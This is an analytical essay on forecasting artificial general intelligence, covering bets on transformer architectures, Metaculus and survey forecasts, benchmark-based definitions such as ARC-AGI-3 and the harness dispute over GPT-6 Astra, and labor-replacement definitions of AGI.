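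Rush had a good reason to expect a change. In standard attention, a transformer compares each token with the others, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. Researchers were already developing state-space models, which read a text in order and keep a running summary of fixed size, so the computation they need grows only in proportion to the text's length. In late 2023 one of these, Mamba, matched transformers of similar size on language tasks, though the models compared were small.

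With less than four weeks left, Frankle is almost certain to win. The leading language models still rely on attention, and Astra's looped transformer is a transformer. A Metaculus question on the same claim, opened in 2024, stood at 98 percent in October 2025, with 19 forecasters. Manifold was at only 64 percent in April 2026. Few people can have expected the technology to change enough in the remaining eight months to alter the outcome, so the gap probably reflects a small market and doubts about what counts as "Transformer-like".

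Those doubts are reasonable. Nvidia's Nemotron-H models, released in 2025, use attention in only about 8 percent of their layers and rely mostly on Mamba to move information between tokens. Manifold's question *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* counts a model as a transformer only if it moves information between tokens mostly through attention, so Nemotron-H would not qualify. Frankle and Rush's looser wording might include it. If such a hybrid had taken the lead in 2026, the two of them would have had to settle a question of definition rather than technology.

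In February 2026, the market on whether transformers would last until the first AGI stood at 44 percent. Traders were evidently more confident that transformers would last until January.

### World models and other routes

The best-known rival design comes from Yann LeCun, who set it out in June 2022 in a paper called "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence". He argued that a language model can't be reliable, because it may go wrong at every token. If each token has a chance e of spoiling the answer, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is

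(1 − e)^n

If each token had an independent 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer would be correct 37 percent of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never.

He has also compared the models with children. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at 2 million bytes a second, has taken in roughly 10^14 bytes through her eyes. That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, and from it she has learned things about the physical world that no book explains.

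LeCun therefore wants AI to learn a world model, a model of how the world changes and how actions affect it. Developers would hide part of a video and train a network to predict an abstract summary of the missing part. The network could learn that a car will reach the corner without predicting how every leaf on a tree moves. An agent would then use the model to predict the results of several actions and choose the best one. In 2025 his group at Meta trained such a network, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data. LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs to develop the approach.

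Yann LeCun was too pessimistic about language models, while his forecast that world models will lead to AGI is still open. In January 2022 he thought that no language model, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn from text that pushing a table also moves an object resting on it. By the end of that year, OpenAI's models could get this right. His formula for how errors accumulate in a model's output assumes that the model can't notice its own mistakes, but reasoning models often go back and correct them. V-JEPA 2 shows that his approach to world models works for simple robot tasks, which is a long way from general intelligence.

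Some people at the leading companies also expect a new design. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as betting that someone will find an architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on its predecessors. The article makes the same prediction and cites mathematical results showing that attention inherently requires a lot of computation on long texts. These results explain why a replacement would be valuable, but they don't identify one. Altman doesn't name a design either, so his bet fails the test of being specific.

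RAND's *Charting Multiple Courses to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) also can't be judged right or wrong about the form of AGI, because it recommends investing in several designs without saying how likely each is to succeed. According to the summary in AEI's *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025), RAND's researchers doubted that larger language models would be enough for AGI, citing the models' confident errors, their tendency to memorize instead of reason, the limited supply of good text and the cost of energy. They recommended that the United States also invest in alternatives, such as networks with built-in knowledge of physics and computing inspired by the brain, which is sensible advice for someone who doesn't know which design will succeed.

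Later test results count strongly against the complaint about memorization. Raschka reports that Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles that test how well a system generalizes, while one of OpenAI's previous models scored 7.8 percent.

### What researchers expected

Surveys can show what the serious rivals were at a given time. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked several groups of experts which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Respondents could choose as many as they liked:

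| Approach | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 48% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42% |
| Algorithms from computational neuroscience | 42% |
| Artificial neural networks | 40% |
| Faster computing hardware | 37% |
| Large datasets | 36% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29% |

Today's systems came from combining neural networks, hardware and data, none of which was among the experts' top three choices. The figures were close, though, so the result reflects a lack of strong opinion more than a wrong answer. Brain emulation divided the experts much more. Among people who had attended conferences on AGI, 46 percent chose it, but none of the respondents from the 100 most-cited AI researchers did, and so far they have been right.

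Later surveys asked directly about scaling. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked 480 language researchers whether bigger versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in their field. Only 17 percent agreed, although on average respondents guessed that 47 percent of their colleagues would. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, in which 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

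People who expect scaling to produce AGI have mostly been a minority among researchers, and they will deserve a lot of credit if they turn out to be right. But the AAAI question does not define "current approach". Someone who thought AGI needed one new training method would have answered "unlikely", even if she expected AGI to be a very large transformer. It would be more useful to ask researchers how probable they think each of several named designs is. Their answers could also show whether the skeptics agree on an alternative, which they did not in 2013.

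### Why the next model is easier to predict than the next decade

Kokotajlo's success and Frankle's likely win both depended on the transformer staying in use. One reason it has is that AI companies own huge numbers of chips that are very good at multiplying large grids of numbers, which gives an advantage to designs that keep those chips busy. Sara Hooker, then at Google, called this the "hardware lottery" in 2020. The transformer itself won partly because it kept chips busier than its predecessors, which had to process a training text one word at a time. In 2024 the startup Etched announced a chip that would run only transformers, an expensive bet that they would stay in use.

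Transformers also have an advantage because programmers have spent years making attention run fast, and researchers know which settings work when they train a very large transformer. A new design has to beat the transformer without that help. One trader in the Manifold market on the wager sold his bet against transformers because he expected researchers to mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead.

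Developers choose an architecture before they spend months on pretraining and more months on reinforcement learning and testing, so they have probably already chosen the architecture of a model that will come out next spring. Predicting it correctly mostly means finding out what the developer has decided, and people inside the company can do this much better than outsiders.

Of these constraints, a training cycle may last a year and a generation of chips perhaps five, while researchers' habits can last until a new group takes over. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that a new architecture replaces the leading one, the present one has a 59 percent chance of still leading after five years and a 35 percent chance after ten. Recurrent networks were the leading architecture for language from about 2014 to 2018, and transformers have been since. One replacement in about twelve years suggests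 a rate of around 8 percent a year, but an estimate from a single event is very uncertain.

The past rate may also be too low for the future. If AI makes research 1.7 times as fast, a 10 percent chance of replacement per year becomes about 16 percent, and the chance that the present architecture lasts five years falls from 59 to 41 percent. AI systems that write good code could write the software that new designs lack, which would remove one of the transformer's advantages. In *AI 2027*, thousands of automated researchers make neuralese practical.

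Broad forecasts of form stay accurate longer than detailed ones, as Rescher's trade-off between detail and certainty implies. Deep learning has been the main approach in AI research since about 2012, and the transformer has been the main architecture for language since about 2018, while heavy use of reinforcement learning for reasoning became standard only after 2024.

### The forecasts nobody remembers

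People still read Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", because it was largely right. Apolo calls Kokotajlo the only person who predicted how AI would unfold, at a time when almost nobody else was making concrete predictions. Luck alone is a poor explanation, because the forecast was far more detailed than a few yes-or-no guesses. But if enough people make forecasts, some will look like experts by chance. If 200 people each made five yes-or-no guesses about design by tossing a coin, about six of them would get all five right. Nobody has counted the other forecasts from 2021, so nobody knows how many similar attempts failed.

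Some failed forecasts were once as prominent as Kokotajlo's successful one is now. In 1982 Japan's government began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers, on the theory that advanced AI would run on logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from stated facts and rules. The project's engineers built special machines for this, but ordinary computers soon caught up with them, and the project ended without reaching its most ambitious goals. Judging forecasts of form by either case alone would be misleading.

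*AI 2027* is a fairer test than the 2021 post, because thousands of people read it before they could know how it would turn out. The State of AI Report is a better test still, because it has graded all 69 of the forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses, for a success rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for the partial successes. However, the report grades its own forecasts, and they look only about a year ahead, so its record is weak evidence about whether anyone can predict a design five or ten years away. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. Frankle and Rush are due to add a resolved forecast on January 1.

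## Defining AGI by test results

Frankle and Rush can settle their bet in January because they agreed in advance on what would count as winning. AGI forecasters need a similar agreement. They could choose a set of tests and define AGI as any system that passes them all.

### Metaculus's two questions

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, put such a list to the forecasters on Metaculus. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the original text. A "weakly general" system would have to do four things that a typical college graduate finds easy:

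- Hold a typed conversation well enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a program that judges could not tell from a person.
- Score at least 90 percent on Winograd schemas. These are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader needs common sense to work out what "it" means.
- Do as well as a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages.
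- Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen alone, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

One "unified" system must do all four. The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system or developers credibly state that they have one. If people dispute the case, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice vote on it.

A stricter Metaculus question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), followed in August. Under the conditions listed in Manifold's prediction market of the same name, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose it and can send images and audio. It must control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. It must also average at least 90 percent on MMLU, with at least 75 percent in every subject, and solve 90 percent of a set of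 interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. Again, one unified system must meet all the conditions.

Both forecasts have moved a long way. A reader's comment on *6 year decrease of Metaculus AGI prediction* notes that the median for weakly general AI was 2032 in August 2020 and 2047 in October 2021. Soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the weak median had moved about 17 years earlier in a year, and the stricter one about 26. A copy of the stricter question in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* and later listings from Metaculus itself give the more recent figures:

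| Date of forecast | Median, weakly general AI | Median, general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Both questions were still open at the date of the table's last row. The median date forecast for the weak question was 20 months later than it had been in the spring of 2023, although language models had improved greatly in between.

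### Waiting for Montezuma

Some of the weak question's tests are now out of date. The Loebner contest last ran in 2019, so nobody can win its silver prize. The question's original text allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data. Today's models are trained on much of the public internet, including old exams, so a company would struggle to show that its data contained fewer than ten. The question no longer includes that limit.

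Language models have probably passed three of the four tests. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick credited GPT-3 with passing the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 the SAT and GPT-4.5 the Turing test. Crediting GPT-3 was generous, because it got only about 78 percent on Winogrande, the harder set that the question gives as an example, but newer models are far stronger.

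The remaining test is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI trained a program that occasionally finished the first level, but it practiced for about 2 billion frames. At 60 frames a second, that is more than 9,000 hours, about 90 times what the question allows. Since then, the leading companies have had little commercial reason to try the game with a general model. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet on "no" because of this game and the requirement for a unified system.

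A system can't satisfy the whole list until it satisfies the slowest item. If T₁ to T₄ are the dates at which AI first passes each test, the date for the set is

T ≥ max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄)

The question could resolve later than the date on which the last test is first passed, because different systems may pass different tests. Three tests have already been passed, so the median forecast of September 2027 probably depends largely on when someone will test a leading model on a 1984 video game. OpenAI might be able to resolve the question within a week by running that test.

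In January 2025, the programmer koratkar (2025) argued that the question was already "resolved in spirit". He had OpenAI's Operator agent play a simplified game of the same kind, and it won, though only after several hints. That is a reasonable view of what the question's author cared about, but people who forecast the spirit of a question will disagree about when it has come true. The written conditions were meant to prevent such disagreement.

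The stricter question had a similar weakness in its MMLU condition. In 2024 researchers checked a sample of MMLU and found errors in 57 percent of the virology questions. A system that knew virology perfectly would lose marks wherever the answer key was wrong, and might never reach the 75 percent minimum required in each subject. Markets that are supposed to follow the same question may also have different conditions. By February 2026 Longterm Wiki's copy required only the 90 percent average, while Manifold's still had the minimum for every subject.

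The word "unified" also puts a condition on form into what looks like a definition of capability, because the questions exclude a system "cobbled together" from specialized parts. If a company sold a service in which one model handled conversation and passed video games to another, a customer might see no difference from a single model, but the question's author could refuse to count it. The patchwork AGI that Tomašev and colleagues expect could do everything on either list and still not qualify. Someone who forecasts a late date on Metaculus may therefore expect slow progress, or fast progress by a collection of agents, and the median doesn't show which.

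### Levels and profiles

Later definitions tried to avoid depending on a handful of tests. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind published "Levels of AGI", which grades a system separately on performance and generality. Performance has five levels above "no AI":

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
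| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The percentiles refer to people who have the skill, so a system rated competent at translating French must beat half of those who know French. The paper classes each system as either narrow or general. It rates Deep Blue as virtuoso and narrow, and ChatGPT as emerging and general. The paper leaves out physical tasks. It also deliberately ignores how a system works, which removes the problem with "unified".

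Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, reports that the paper's 2025 update still rated the best systems as emerging. They were superhuman at recalling information and expert at coding tasks several hours long, but worse than almost anyone at jobs like organizing a contractor to decorate a bathroom. Separating the two scales makes this pattern easier to describe, but it doesn't supply resolution criteria, because the paper requires a wide range of tasks without specifying which ones. To settle a bet on "competent AGI by 2028", someone would first have to choose the tasks and measure skilled people on them.

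Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and more than thirty colleagues went further in "A Definition of AGI" (2025). They define AGI as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each of ten abilities is worth 10 points:

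| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score is less informative than the scores for individual abilities. GPT-5 gained 30 points without any improvement in storing memories, and a later model could reach 90 and still forget every customer it dealt with the day before. If AGI means 100 points, its date depends on whichever ability improves most slowly, just as the Metaculus forecast depends on Montezuma's Revenge. Unlike the game, long-term memory is important for most kinds of work, and companies have strong reasons to improve it.

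Todd expected GPT-5.4, running inside agent software, to score higher, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100. He also guessed that a score of 100 would not be enough, because some abilities are hard to test. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide a gap with a workaround, such as giving a model with no long-term memory a very long text to reread.

### The argument over Astra

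On September 6, 2026, days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted, "AGI has arrived." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) also quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Neither gave a definition or a test. Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

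Astra scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems. But AGI Society also lists scores of 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. Someone who defined AGI as 95 percent on a hard benchmark could conclude either that Astra was AGI or that it wasn't, depending on which benchmark they chose.

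The most disputed result came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports two scores for Astra, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The difference comes mainly from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves.

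In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize tried both at several settings for how much Astra reasons before it moves:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
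| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness affected Astra's score far more than reasoning effort did. With the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra beat its best standard score by 34 points. The 99.9 percent run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

Raschka and many others compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which acknowledges that TNW published the same comparison, points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. The fair figure for Astra is therefore its 62.7 percent on the same harness, which is still eight times the score Sol got less than two months earlier.

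There is a good case for each harness. People who play these games remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so a model that has to start again from its notes is at an odd disadvantage. But a common harness lets outsiders compare models from different companies. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, which Astra did not do.

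ARC Prize did not claim that the higher score made Astra AGI either. When it launched the benchmark, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games also have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. But ARC Prize was impressed that Astra, with the adapter, needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

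Marcus preferred a different test. At the end of 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had listed ten tasks, and they agreed that an AI able to do eight would be strong evidence of generality. Seven of the tasks are things that many educated people or professionals can do:

- follow the plot of a new film
- answer questions about a new novel
- write a short biography without inventing facts
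- learn a new video game within hours
- write a legal brief that cites only real cases
- write 10,000 lines of working code
- turn a mathematical proof into a form a computer can check

The other three are to write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

Forrester is right that some of the ten tasks Marcus argues from sound more like superintelligence. An AI that did everything except the three prize-level tasks would score seven and fail, so reaching the threshold of eight requires at least one achievement that almost no human could match. Forrester also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, since he argued from these tasks after helping to develop the Hendrycks definition. That charge is unfair, because the list of tasks is older than the definition.

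That summer, Aguilera Briones (2026) had shown in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that whether current systems count as AGI depends on the definition. He took the claim that they are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only definitions based on task performance supported it. He did the scoring alone, so another researcher might disagree about particular cases, but his general point applies to the argument over Astra. ARC Prize measures how efficiently a system learns, while Hendrycks and colleagues measure a profile of abilities, so neither score is an estimate of the other.

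### Four faults, and how to repair them

Models saturated ARC-AGI-3 within months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores below half a percent for two leading models from earlier in 2026. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, models from Google and Anthropic were above 97 percent by early November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 100 percent on November 17. Even when such scores are accurate, people tend to conclude that the test was too easy, not that AGI has arrived. The Decoder cites the computer scientist Larry Tesler's remark that AI is always whatever computers can't do yet. Harder tests distinguish between models again, but a forecast tied to "the hardest current test" has a target that keeps changing.

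Training to the test is a separate problem, and can occur long before saturation. It makes a pass weaker evidence that a system is AGI. Suppose an AGI would pass some test 95 percent of the time and a lesser system 5 percent of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that a system is AGI by 19. If developers train their models for the test until lesser systems pass half the time, a pass multiplies those odds by only 1.9.

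As a precaution, test designers usually keep their questions secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation reports leading scores only on tasks it has not published, to reduce the risk that models have seen them. This stops a model from memorizing the answers, but its developers can still invent thousands of similar puzzles and train it on those. A better check is to change the format of the puzzles as well and see whether the model can still solve them.

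Even a secret, difficult test can consist of the wrong tasks. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that Metaculus's stricter question is both too demanding and too lenient. It requires a robot that can build a model car, although an AI could do most remote office work without that ability. Yet it doesn't require the AI to carry out a long project or have a new scientific idea. To fix this, the test's designers need a better sample of the work they care about.

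Finally, a score is hard to interpret if nobody has said what system took the test. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5, which had an official score of 30.16 percent, got 99.95 percent with the company's own harness. The rise of about 70 points is nearly twice the 37-point gap between Astra's best scores in its two harnesses, though Strands was advertising its software, so its figure needs more caution than ARC Prize's. It can also be unclear which model did the work. Within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI announced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. AGI Society points out that a stronger internal model found the proof, while Astra formalized and verified it. People who credit "OpenAI's AI" with both are describing a collection of the company's systems. That may be a sensible thing to forecast,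 but it is not what Huang was talking about.

This last fault is the easiest to fix. Forecasters can specify the harness, the tools, the number of attempts, the budget, and whether several models may share the work. ARC Prize now publishes separately labeled results from its two harnesses.

### Why forecasters still use tests

Despite these faults, outsiders can check a test result quickly. Metaculus has a question about the highest score achieved before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles, and it listed a median forecast of 96.5 percent. By November 20, the best score on ARC Prize's list was 95.8 percent. Settling the question in January should take a few minutes.

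People can disagree more about whether an AI has met a description in ordinary language, though such descriptions sound closer to what people care about. One prediction in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) was about whether an AI would play Pokémon "at least as well as a typical ten year old". In May, Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red for the first time, in about 112,000 steps. Anyone scoring the prediction has to decide whether finishing is enough or whether a child would have taken a more direct route.

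Forecasters have also shown some skill at predicting scores. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people predicted results on five benchmarks about a year ahead, and the median forecast was mostly accurate. Such short-range forecasts of particular tests don't show that anyone can predict when AGI will arrive, but a series of them can show whose view of AI progress is reliable.

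Test results are also available early. Astra's scores were public within days of its release, before most companies had tried it, whereas a change in employment would take much longer to appear in official statistics. Some researchers have built benchmarks from work that people were paid to do, to make the tasks more representative while keeping this advantage.

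## Defining AGI by the replacement of human labor

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which AI programs would pass if they could do the jobs that people ordinarily do. The Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* quotes his suggestion that researchers could measure progress by the fraction of these jobs that machines perform acceptably. The employment test is an example of an economic-substitution definition, which defines AGI by its ability to do paid human work, often at a stated cost. One attraction of this approach is that employers already have to judge whether work is good enough to pay for.

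### From the employment test to the LEAP panel

Nilsson soon relaxed his test. According to MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), he decided that people need only be able to automate the jobs, not have already done so, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. MIRI, a nonprofit institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, suggested making the test precise with a list of important jobs and a vocational exam for each. It admitted that this would be somewhat unfair, since probably no single person could pass all the exams. The jobs Nilsson listed for the test in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008) included physical ones, so a program confined to a computer would fail.

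The best-known definition of this kind is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't specify how to measure "most", which humans the systems must outperform or how much the systems may cost. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing on definitions, uses a stricter version, in which AI automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months.

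Survey researchers needed more exact definitions because they were asking for dates. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2040 to 2050. A 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks. It asked when machines would collectively be able to do more than 90 percent of those tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gives that survey's median as 2060.

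The most detailed version comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked its LEAP panel about AGI in April and May 2026. Under the definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
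- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor.

The definitions differ in what they require, even though all of them concern paid work:

| Definition | Work covered | Whom AI must match or beat | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson, 2005 | Jobs people ordinarily do | Acceptable performance | None |
| OpenAI, 2018 | Most economically valuable work | "Humans" | None |
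| 2019 survey | Over 90% of O\*NET tasks | Median paid worker of 2019 | None |
| LEAP, 2026 | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Five times human cost |

The median LEAP expert gave 2050 as the date for AGI, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. But these dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. Multiplying the two gives only about a 40 percent chance by 2050. To reach 50 percent overall, the conditional probability has to reach 62.5 percent, and a straight line between the experts' figures puts that in about 2057. (The calculation is rough, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.)

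The panelists were also forecasting one another's opinions, because the question resolves when more than half of LEAP panelists agree that AGI exists by this definition. That gives a clear way to settle the question, but a panelist who expects her colleagues to be slow to recognize AGI should give a later date than the one on which she expects it to arrive. Questions of this kind are easy to misinterpret. The Forecasting Research Institute itself reported the answers to an earlier question about panel opinion as ordinary probabilities, and corrected the error after readers of its *Introducing LEAP* objected.

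### Tasks in 2047, occupations in 2116

In the largest published survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked about the replacement of labor in two ways and got answers 69 years apart. In the fall of 2023, they surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues in the previous year. They asked 1,714 of them about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked 774 about full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

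| | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by | 50 percent date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| FAOL (every occupation) | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

An occupation consists of tasks, and coordinating those tasks is one more task. So if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every occupation too. The chance of FAOL by any given year should therefore be at least as high as the chance of HLMI, but the researchers estimated it to be much lower. Respondents did the same in the first survey of the series, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They gave a 50% chance of FAOL within 122 years, by about 2138, and a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061.

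Grace and colleagues don't know why the HLMI and FAOL forecasts differ, but they suggest several reasons. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This is unlikely to explain much of the gap. In the raw answers given in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), respondents who estimated the chances within 20 years gave HLMI 34.7 percent and FAOL 12.3 percent on average. For disruption to explain the whole gap, they would have to think that science has about a 65 percent chance (1 − 12.3/34.7) of major disruption within those 20 years.

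Another suggestion is that people think of physical work when they hear "occupation" but not when they hear "task". The survey contains some evidence against this. When respondents named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable, the two most common categories were computing and mathematics (91 answers) and the sciences (77). Healthcare, which includes some physical jobs, came third, but management and the arts came next.

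Some respondents may have ignored the instruction and imagined firms actually replacing all their workers. Sarma and colleagues say FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, which contradicts the survey's wording. Since careful readers have made this mistake, researchers hurrying through a questionnaire could have made it too.

The order of the questions may matter even more. Before estimating FAOL, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job likely to be among the last automated. So they had just thought about the hardest case, which determines the date for "all occupations". People asked about "every task" were not prompted this way and may have pictured a typical task. Grace and colleagues could test this by asking half of the next HLMI group to name the hardest task first.

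The 2116 date also doesn't represent a typical opinion. When Adamczewski plotted the probabilities for FAOL by 2080 and 2100, he found one large cluster near zero and another near 100 percent. Two such groups can average 50 percent even if nobody in either gives that answer. He combined the answers about tasks and occupations and used medians instead of averages, which gave a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. As a single date from the survey, 2073 is more defensible than 2047 or 2116, but it still merges answers to what respondents may have understood as two different questions. Adamczewski also found that writers had reported the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date, so most readers have seen only the earlier one.

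AI Impacts, the project behind these surveys, has since added a 2024 survey. The full title of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* ends with "sooner than we thought", so the trend toward earlier dates seems to have continued.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses HLMI in a narrower sense, to mean AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Respondents to its 2025 survey gave a median of 2030. Leaving out physical work makes the target easier to reach, but the respondents were also volunteers with unusually early expectations. Epoch AI found that those who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the following year's results about as well as those who expected it later, so their record doesn't show which group is right.

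### What a labor definition repairs

Test-based definitions of AGI have problems with saturation, training to the test, unrepresentative tasks and vagueness about which system took the test. Defining AGI by the replacement of human labor addresses some of these problems better than others.

Definitions based on replacing human labor largely avoid saturation, because it would be hard to dismiss all paid work as too easy a test. If machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people, there would be no harder jobs left to test them on, at least until people invented some.

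This definition also makes training to the test much less of a problem, because a developer who trained a model to do every kind of paid work well would have built AGI. But nobody can test a system on all paid work. If researchers test it on a sample of a few hundred jobs or assignments, developers can train on similar ones.

The tasks are also more representative if the forecaster cares about the economy, because people pay for tax returns but not for solutions to ARC puzzles. Payment is an imperfect guide to importance, though. It leaves out parents looking after their own children. It also gives little weight to scientific discovery, which few people do for a living, so a system could do 90 percent of paid tasks without ever producing an important new idea.

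The fourth problem mostly remains. The 2019 survey allowed machines to do the work "collectively", so a group of specialized agents would count. LEAP's question refers to "a commercially available AI system" without specifying whether several models may share the work. Forecasters also need to specify how much human help the system may have. If a lawyer spends ten minutes correcting a contract that would have taken her five hours to write, AI has done nearly all of the work, but not "unaided", as Grace and colleagues require.

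### Sixty farmers

To measure the share of work that machines can do, someone has to decide how much each job counts. If job i has weight wᵢ, and aᵢ is 1 when machines can do the job and 0 when they can't, the share is

S = (sum of wᵢ × aᵢ) / (sum of wᵢ)

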